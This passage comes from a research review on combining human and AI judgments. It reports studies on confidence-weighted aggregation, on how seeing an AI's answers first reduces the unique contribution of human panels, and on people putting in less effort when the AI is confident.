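Other ways of combining separate answers can succeed when the AI is more accurate. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, weighted each judgment by its confidence. According to *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, the combination can outperform either party even on tasks where the AI is superior. This agrees with the earlier formula of Steyvers and colleagues, in which a weaker party's prediction can add information however large the accuracy gap is.

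### When people see the AI's answer first

Headroom measured from separate answers applies to people who have not seen the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues also tested people who saw up to three candidate answers from the AI before choosing. Panels of these people scored 61.7%, almost the same as the 62.5% for unaided panels. But on the items that the AI alone got wrong, panel accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Headroom, the share of items that only people got right, therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%, even though people and the AI remained closely matched in overall accuracy.

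The researchers could not establish that they had assigned people to these groups at random, so other differences may have contributed. Also, on two datasets, the version of the AI that gave advice lacked the web search that the standalone version had.

Advice can change people's effort as well as their answers. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight and put in less effort when the AI was confident. Someone who is as accurate as the AI when working alone may therefore contribute less after seeing a confident answer from it. Researchers can't measure any resulting loss of accuracy using answers collected separately from people and the AI.
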